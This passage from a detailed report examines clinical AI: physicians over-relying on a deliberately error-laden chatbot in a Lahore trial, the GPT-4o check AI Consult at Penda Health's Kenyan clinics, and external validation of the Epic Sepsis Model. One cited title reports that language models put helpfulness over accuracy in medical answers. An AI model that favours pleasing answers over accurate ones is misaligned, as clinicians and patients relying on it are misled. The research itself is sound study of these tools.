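If she can't tell from the case itself who is right, she should defer to the AI. With an AI that is right only half the time, the same calculation gives 0.30, and she should keep her own answer. The physicians in Lahore could not have known in advance that the researchers had made their chatbot so unreliable. Encouraging doctors to resist good systems also has a downside. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, cites data suggesting that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people working with AI.

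These odds are only a starting point, and the details of a case should change them. Suppose that wrong recommendations cite a non-existent test 20 times as often as right ones do. A physician who notices such a citation should go from odds of about four to one in favour of the AI to about five to one against it. The relative performance of doctor and AI can therefore justify a good deal of deference in general, but it doesn't excuse deference in the myasthenia case. The important question is whether the physicians checked the recommendation against the vignette, which can't be determined from their scores.

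Evidence from elsewhere suggests that doctors often miss such signs. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, describes a study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both a benefit and a risk. Forty-six physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with an LLM, so using it helped on average. But they were less discerning when a citation seemed to support the LLM's answer. When their own answer was wrong and the LLM's was right, they switched 77% of the time with such a citation and 34% without one. They resisted wrong answers 35% of the time with such a citation and 92% without one. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so the answers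 with supporting citations may have been the more convincing ones.

The Lahore trial establishes that physicians over-relied on the chatbot's advice. Automation bias is probably part of the reason, since the myasthenia error was easy to check. To isolate that bias, the researchers would have needed to show some physicians the same faulty text under a colleague's name and give others no advice. *Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models* (2026) summarizes Rodman and Zwaan's proposal for something like the second comparison, which would test whether a clinician and an AI together reason better than the clinician alone. Sánchez finds it plausible that a chatbot's fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but the studies in that review had not tested the idea directly.

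### Teaching clinicians about AI

Every physician in the Lahore trial had taken the AI-literacy course, so the trial can't support Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference to automation bias. Untrained physicians might have lost more than the 14 points these physicians lost, or they might have lost fewer if 20 hours of practice with LLMs made the trained physicians readier to consult one. The result does show that physicians can still make many errors after a course of this kind, even when it teaches critical evaluation.

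Some evidence suggests that training helps doctors get more out of a chatbot that gives sound advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found no significant gain when US physicians had access to GPT-4, whereas the trained physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial gained 28 points from GPT-4o. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that benefits may be larger when AI support comes with AI-literacy training. But the US and Pakistani trials also differed in model and physicians. In Pakistan, the physicians without GPT-4o had also taken the course, so the 28 points measure the benefit of GPT-4o to trained physicians.

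A course can also raise trust without making anyone better at spotting errors. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, doctors scored higher on a test after a short course than before it, but they could use AI only in the second test, so the effect of the course can't be separated from that of the tool. After the course, the doctors also rated AI as more accurate and felt more confident using it. In the formula for team accuracy, that attitude would tend to raise both *c*, the share of right advice that clinicians follow, and *w*, the share of wrong advice they follow, whereas a useful course has to widen the gap between the two.

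Medical training may partly serve this purpose. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to each read notes from four real cases and decide whether the children needed an autism evaluation. In two of the four cases, software underlined behaviours relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. About half of the clinicians had finished their medical training, and none had any formal education in AI. The table gives the number of correct decisions.

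| | No software | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 13 of 20 | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Medical training complete | 15 of 22 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

When the software was wrong, the trainees got every case wrong, while the qualified clinicians mostly rejected its advice. The difference in pattern is statistically significant, but it is based on ten decisions made with wrong advice. The qualified clinicians also did worse with correct advice than with no software. This may be due to chance or to under-reliance, which the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment avoided. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI-literacy training for clinicians who use such tools, which is reasonable, but their study did not test it.

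One of their cases also shows why it is hard to blame the software for every error. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not, and four of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion decided wrongly, as did three of the six who read the same notes without it.

Some schools now teach the subject before students reach the wards. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. The weakest students gained most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the rest did. Hayden and colleagues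 infer from this that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful, but the ratings may show only that students knew when they had changed their minds. All the students heard the lecture, so its effect is as unclear as that of the course in Pakistan.

General lectures on the limits of AI may be too abstract to help a doctor faced with a particular wrong answer. Danielle Bitterman, a researcher quoted in Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, wants training to show clinicians and patients the types of errors the models make. Such a course might give doctors a dozen recommendations, some sound and some with invented tests or overlooked findings, and have them practise telling the two apart. The pilot by Choudhury and colleagues is a reason for caution, because feedback after every decision did not improve the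 rejection of bad advice. However, participants learned only whether the AI had been right, not what to look for. A fair test would assign some doctors to such a course and others to a general one, then count how often each group accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. The Lahore team's next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again recruited AI-trained physicians but tested on-screen cues instead.

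## An AI safety check in Kenyan primary care clinics

The physicians in Lahore could consult a chatbot, but the researchers had deliberately put errors in some of its advice. At a group of clinics in Kenya, the same model, GPT-4o, checks the records of real patients while clinicians type them. Most of its warnings there are sound, and the more common problem is that clinicians don't fully act on them.

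Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. Penda's software, AI Consult, displayed a yellow box on her screen with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

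### Why clinicians skipped the first version

The first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, gave advice only on request. The clinician pressed a button in the patient's electronic record and chose a type of feedback. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed system logs and found that use was lower at the start, rising from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months.

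Part of the reason was effort, since asking for advice interrupted the visit and the replies could be long. Clinicians chose the short summary for 61% of their requests. The other part was confidence. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians first decided whether a case needed a second opinion, and tended not to ask when it looked familiar. But a clinician who has overlooked something doesn't know she has a reason to ask, and Njeri would have seen no reason to ask about a cold.

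In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the first version of the AI. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of these visits. Many of those notes were already adequate, but the reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the initial notes, and the AI's advice reduced the risk in only 118 visits.

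### How the second version works

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends GPT-4o what she has entered so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers. Penda had considered running the check later, when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

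Each check is a new conversation with the model, made up of instructions for that stage of the visit and the patient's data. The first check covers age, sex, any recorded pregnancy, vital signs and the main complaint. Later checks add the notes, then the test results, then the diagnosis, and finally the medicines and referrals. The model must return one colour, a reason and a suggested action, and it replies in less than three seconds on average.

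Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which she must acknowledge before she can continue. She can then leave her decision unchanged or revise it, in which case the software runs the check again.

In one example from Korom and colleagues, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test showed anaemia. After a red alert that the diagnosis didn't account for the anaemia, the clinician added iron deficiency. In another example, a clinician withdrew an unnecessary antibiotic from a toddler with diarrhoea.

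### Setting thresholds in words

Penda controls how often AI Consult interrupts by describing in its instructions what deserves each colour and adding worked examples. A hospital can reduce alerts from a conventional risk alarm by raising its probability threshold, but AI Consult has no such threshold. Under the instructions, a child with difficulty breathing and no recorded breathing rate gets a red. An incomplete history also often got a red at first, but this produced so many alerts that Penda relaxed the rule. The instructions now give the example of a patient with a mild sore throat, for whom a missing sexual history should not trigger a red.

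Some needless alerts became apparent only when the tool was in use. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. In testing, acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of whatever the clinician was still typing, which could start a series of pop-ups. Both faults risked causing alert fatigue, a familiar problem with hospital alarms.

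Written thresholds can take account of clinical context in a way that a single number cannot, but nobody can calculate in advance how many alerts a new sentence will add or remove. Penda could measure this, though, because it also ran the software silently on the records of clinicians who didn't have access to it. In that group, the first check in at least one category came back red in 45–50% of visits, a high rate for a colour meant to mark critical problems.

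Whether that was too many depends on how often the clinicians were wrong. Korom and colleagues had outside physicians rate the records, then compared those ratings with the last colour in each category.

| Physicians found an error in | Last check red | Last check yellow | Last check green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

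The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about the choice of tests. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The tick solved that problem, but clinicians may also take it as approval, even though a third of the treatment plans with a green tick contained an error by the physicians' standard.

### The 2025 study

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues count 39,849 visits in the study, though their two groups add up to 39,579. They randomly sampled 5,666 visit records for 108 physicians to rate. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had the AI, or that the study was about AI.

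From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In February, the reductions were 6% and 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda noticed that month that clinicians were ignoring many valid red alerts, and began coaching them. Colleagues presented cases in which an alert had helped, and each clinician received her "left in red" rate (the share of her visits in which the last check in any category was still red) and her rank among her peers. The rate started at 35–40% in both groups, then fell to 20% among clinicians with the AI and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The measured benefit therefore came from the software and the coaching together.

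The error rates were high. The reported reductions imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it, and diagnostic errors in about 35% and 29%. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* suggests that the unusually high baseline and a non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the reductions. A high baseline inflates the percentages less than the absolute numbers, such as the estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 Penda visits a year. Two physicians rating the same record agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error, but this kind of noise usually hides a difference between groups rather than creating one.

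OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, advised on the development of AI Consult, chose the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and writing. Several of the authors worked there. Blinding the raters limits how much this involvement could have affected the error counts, and the researchers published their analysis code, though not the patient data. The company still has an interest in which results the paper emphasizes.

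### Learning, or writing for the checker

Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first check came back red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them. But clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts, because the model checks only what they write. A clinician who plans to prescribe an antibiotic for a sore throat, for example, can prevent a red alert by dropping the antibiotic or by recording a finding that justifies it. Recording the finding improves the note if she looked for it and saw it, but the alert disappears even if she didn't, and the note is then worse than before.

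Some evidence suggests that the clinicians were learning. The rate in the other group, whose checks ran silently, stayed at 45–50%, so a change in the season or in the instructions can't explain the fall. First alerts about treatment, which come before the software has commented on that patient's treatment, also became 10 to 15 percentage points less common. Longer notes don't obviously explain the fall either, because over the study notes grew almost as much in the other group (from 400 to 490 characters) as in the AI group (from about 500 to 600).

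Other evidence suggests that clinicians were partly writing for the checker. Penda's coaching ranked them on a measure that the same model produced. Errors in history-taking, where better notes count most, fell by 32%, twice as much as errors in diagnosis. Treatment errors fell by 13% in the physicians' ratings, but by 19% and 22% when Korom and colleagues had two other OpenAI models rate the records. Notes written to pass one LLM's checks may well get better ratings from another. The researchers mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it.

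The tool probably improved both the clinicians' decisions and their notes. The physicians judged the main diagnosis likely to be wrong in 23.2% of visits with the tool and 26.5% without it, a difference that is hard to explain by fuller notes alone. But relevant second diagnoses were missing about 27% of the time in both groups, even though the model is instructed to give a red rating for that kind of omission. A better test of learning would be to switch the software off and see whether the improvement lasts. Another would be to send actors with rehearsed symptoms to the clinics and compare what the clinicians did with what they wrote.

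### The randomized trial

A randomized trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), followed almost at once. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Of these officers, 52 were randomly assigned to have AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the software but had no role in the research. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

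University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. This supports the earlier result with a different panel and funder. It doesn't settle whether clinicians learned from the tool, because the software let them copy the model's suggestions into their notes, and some of the better text may have been GPT-4o's own.

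Measures that depend less on wording barely changed. Clinicians with the AI were no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure or recognizing malnutrition in children. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the estimated odds of failure were lower with it after adjustment (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

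### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The trial assigned clinicians to the two groups, and patients saw whichever clinician was working, so the mix of clinics differed greatly between the groups. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with AI Consult and 401 in the group without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for example because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will look worse even if the software has no effect.

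| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,100 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 11 of 1,100 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where failure is common. The adjusted odds ratio avoids this problem by accounting for differences between clinics. It also accounts for differences between clinicians, since one officer with many patients and many failures can distort a raw total. The main analysis adjusted only for clinic and clinician, so the reversal must come from the mix of the two. Patients' age, sex and diagnoses were similar in both groups, and adjusting for further details such as age moved the estimate only from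 0.77 to 0.72.

The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is imprecise, with an interval running from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. NPR describes the result as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, which is accurate for the adjusted odds but could suggest that fewer patients in the AI group had a failure. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their statistical model pulls each small clinic's estimate towards the overall result.

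They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, which limits how far better decisions can improve outcomes. Some of the control clinicians had probably used AI Consult in the study that ended four days before the trial began. If they had learned anything lasting from it, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

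Good care may also score worse on this outcome. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). A patient who leaves without the antibiotic he wanted may come back sooner, and that return could count as a failure. This can't have mattered much here, since the two groups prescribed antibiotics at similar rates, but it would matter for a tool that reduced antibiotic prescribing.

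### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The six physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice in each, recorded whether the clinician had followed it and judged whether her response was justified. The table gives the numbers from the paper's flow diagram.

| Experts' rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
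| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 195 | 573 | 232 |

About 92% of the advice was sound, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of all the alerts and ignored 23.2%. The experts judged 716 of the 1,000 clinician responses unjustified. The clinician had followed part of the advice in 487 of these cases, none of it in 214, and all of it in 15.

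At least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses (89%) were under-reliance. Clinicians ignored only 26 alerts that the experts rated neutral or worse, so at least 188 of the 214 unjustified refusals involved sound advice. By the same reasoning, at least 446 of the 487 unjustified partial responses did too. Over-reliance was much rarer in absolute terms, with clinicians following nine unsafe alerts fully and 16 partly.

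Over-reliance was rare mainly because unsafe advice was rare. Clinicians followed 78% of the sound advice at least in part, and 60% of the unsafe advice, a gap of only 18 points. These rates roughly correspond to *c* and *w* in the formula for team accuracy. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the sound advice and 21% of the unsafe advice, so although they often neglected sound warnings, they were not especially good at rejecting unsafe ones. The rates for unsafe advice are rough because there were only 42 unsafe alerts, but the review of the first version found a similar rate. Reviewers identified 115 visits with potentially harmful advice, and clinicians had followed it fully or partly in 67 of them (58%).

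That review is also a reason to be cautious about Penda's own assurances. Penda's staff had audited 100 replies from the first version and found none harmful, but the outside reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. At that rate, a sample of 100 should contain about eight, so the two groups probably applied different standards. The reviewers found no cases in which the advice had harmed a patient.

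The 71.6% figure probably overstates how often clinicians were careless. The experts judged each response from the record, while the clinician was with the patient and may have known that he couldn't afford a test or that the pharmacy had run out of a drug. Some clinicians at Penda wrote up visits after sending the patient to collect medicines, so alerts came too late to be useful. Safe advice also isn't always useful, and Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, although they are seldom wrong. But the experts were Kenyan physicians who knew these constraints, and they still thought that clinicians had wrongly dismissed more than 200 alerts.

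Korom and colleagues describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen who died during the first weeks of the 2025 study. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably.

Clinicians in the 2025 study gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, so dislike of the software doesn't explain the neglect. Coaching seems to have mattered more than clinicians' opinion of the software, since it halved the left-in-red rate in that study, whereas the trial added no incentives to follow the advice. But coaching that ranks clinicians on clearing red alerts also gives them a reason to clear the wrong ones, which would raise *w* along with *c*. Penda could reduce that risk by having physicians review a sample of alerts and scoring clinicians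 only on the sound ones.

### A model trained mostly on text from elsewhere

GPT-4o learned mostly from text produced in rich countries, and Kenyan clinics differ from clinics there in the diseases they see, the drugs they use and the tests they can offer. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues write in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* that the usual benchmarks for medical LLMs often fail to reflect such conditions. They also note that models have performed differently on African medical questions than on US licensing exam questions, probably in part because of differences in disease and infrastructure.

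Penda wrote local knowledge into the model's instructions instead of retraining it. The instructions name the antibiotics that Kenyan clinicians should use first for urinary infections, set out how to rehydrate a child, and explain how to read an arm measurement for malnutrition. They warn that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, although its name resembles those of a family of antibiotics. They also tell the model not to require tests that only a larger hospital could do. This approach is cheap and easy to change, but Obong'o and colleagues report that very long instructions made the replies narrower and less accurate.

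The results look good for common illnesses. In the safety review, 99% of the first version's replies agreed with local guidelines, and 94% of its diagnostic reasoning fully suited the patient's circumstances. Many of the patients had coughs, stomach complaints or urinary problems, which doctors everywhere write about. Several mistakes came from local writing habits and geography. The model read "FGC", which Kenyan clinicians use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi lies at about 1,800 metres, where lower levels are normal. Clinicians in the 2025 study asked for better coverage of locally available drugs and of Kenyan guidelines on meningitis and heart attacks.

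A model can also err in Kenya by overestimating how common tropical diseases are. Penda's clinicians often record whether a patient has travelled to a malaria zone, because malaria is less likely in someone who has stayed in Nairobi. The instructions therefore tell the model to consider local disease patterns "without over-indexing on tropical diseases". The trial had too little data to show how well this works for malaria, because its analysis of antimalarial prescriptions covered only 59 patients. Thirteen received the drug without a positive test, six in the AI Consult group and seven in the group without it.

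Such instructions correct mismatches that someone has already noticed. One more line, for example, would fix the misreading of "FGC". If nobody at Penda has thought to mention a disease or local practice, the model relies on its training, and the clinician sees the same green tick or red box as for a common cold.

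## A sepsis alarm that performed differently from hospital to hospital

When AI Consult was wrong about conditions in Nairobi, Penda could add a line to the tool's instructions. Hospitals that installed the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model could choose when it sounded an alert but could not change the formula behind it. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, developed the formula using data from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

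Sepsis develops when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early, but early signs such as a fast pulse and a raised temperature also occur in many other illnesses. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, according to Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures cited in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

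The first version of the model multiplies each relevant item in a patient's record, such as age, pulse, a laboratory result or a prescription, by a fixed weight. It then adds these weighted values and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, and an alert appears when the score reaches the hospital's threshold, which Epic suggested setting between five and eight.

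### The 2021 test in Michigan

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. At a threshold of six, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations and missed 67% of sepsis cases.

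| Hospitalizations | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

With one alert counted per hospitalization, 843 of 6,971 alerts were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%. Among patients without an alert, 5.4% had sepsis. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients with correct alerts, so only 183 alerts, about one in 38, identified a patient with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time.

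Epic disputed the findings. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit doctors and ward nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC covers every possible threshold. Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have caught those 183 patients, whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

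### Learning from what doctors had already noticed

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that the problems started with the training data. Epic had used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model then used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order is a good predictor that the hospital will later bill for sepsis, but a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics doesn't need the alarm.

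Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
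| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians first appeared to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate blood test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model was no better than a coin toss before any such order.

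Some of that decline would affect any model, because records contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, by 0.15, which suggests that the Epic model relied on doctors' suspicions.

Epic's figures and Michigan's also differ partly because they used different definitions of sepsis, and Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite another study that tested the first version against billing codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. They also tested a newer version on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC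 was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. A lower figure at a new hospital can therefore result from a different definition of sepsis rather than from distribution shift.

### Sicker patients and different routines

Comparing hospitals by a single definition removes that problem. One study did this for more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals in one network. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version performed worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. The researchers suggest sepsis is harder to pick out among very sick patients. A patient on chemotherapy, for example, may have an abnormal blood count with or without an infection.

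Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, list the results by hospital. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. The link between sepsis rate and AUROC was weaker at hospitals between these extremes, where one with a rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70 and one with a rate of 6.5% had 0.60. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effect of cancer from that of other serious illness.

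Retraining the model on local data will help less if septic patients are simply harder to tell from the others than if the model learned the wrong weights for them. Dutta and colleagues tested a model trained on their own health system's patients, and its AUROC still fell from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* also found large differences between services within one hospital. Lactate was the only sign or test result it examined that was linked to sepsis in all nine services.

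Local practice also changes what the data mean. An order for blood cultures is a much stronger sign of sepsis at a hospital that takes them only from patients who look gravely ill than at one that takes them from everyone with a fever. Such differences matter most for a model that relies on clinicians' orders.

A sepsis model can keep its accuracy when used at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University, at four sites in a community health system and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960.

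### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum. Each hospital can adjust the new version to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organizations still had the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it locally. To compare the systems fairly, they set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

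| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at every site and every threshold. In Michigan, the share of patients without sepsis who triggered an alert was 17%, the same as in 2021, but the share of cases caught rose from 33% to 60%. (The two studies defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is approximate.)

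The thresholds varied widely even after local adjustment. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. A sepsis score is of little use for alerts until a hospital has worked out its own threshold, whereas AI Consult doesn't need a numerical threshold.

The site with the best AUROC did not have the most reliable alerts. Let *p* be the share of patients with sepsis, *s* the share of those patients who trigger an alert, and *f* the share of other patients who do. Then

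**Positive predictive value = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))**

For Oregon this gives (0.60 × 0.064) / (0.60 × 0.064 + 0.12 × 0.936) ≈ 0.25, rather than the table's 26%, because the inputs are rounded. MetroHealth's false-alarm rate was a third of Oregon's, but sepsis was less than a third as common there, so a smaller share of its alerts were correct. When a condition is this rare, even a model that ranks patients well will produce mostly false alarms.

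The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new version gives unreliable scores in the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. If the excluded Michigan cases count as misses, the alarm caught about 42% of all sepsis patients there.

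The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. But when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although they say they found no significant decline of this kind. A measure of the alerts' precision also rose, so the restriction may also have changed which patients were in the comparison.

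Patel and colleagues pooled studies of the first version and found an AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's range. Nine of the 11 sites are the hospitals in the single network, and the other two are the same Michigan hospital in overlapping periods, so the pool is narrower than the number of sites suggests. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that the four-system study had since validated the current one. Epic's point about the older models is fair, although many hospitals still had the old model in 2025. Its account of the four-system study is selective, because that study also reports wide variation and many false alarms.

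### Whether patients did better

Accuracy matters less than whether patients benefit. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compares one health system before and after its clinicians could see the model's output. In the four months after the change, 1.21% of 14,254 inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% that researchers estimated from the earlier period would have died without the model. Long stays and antibiotic use were also lower than expected.

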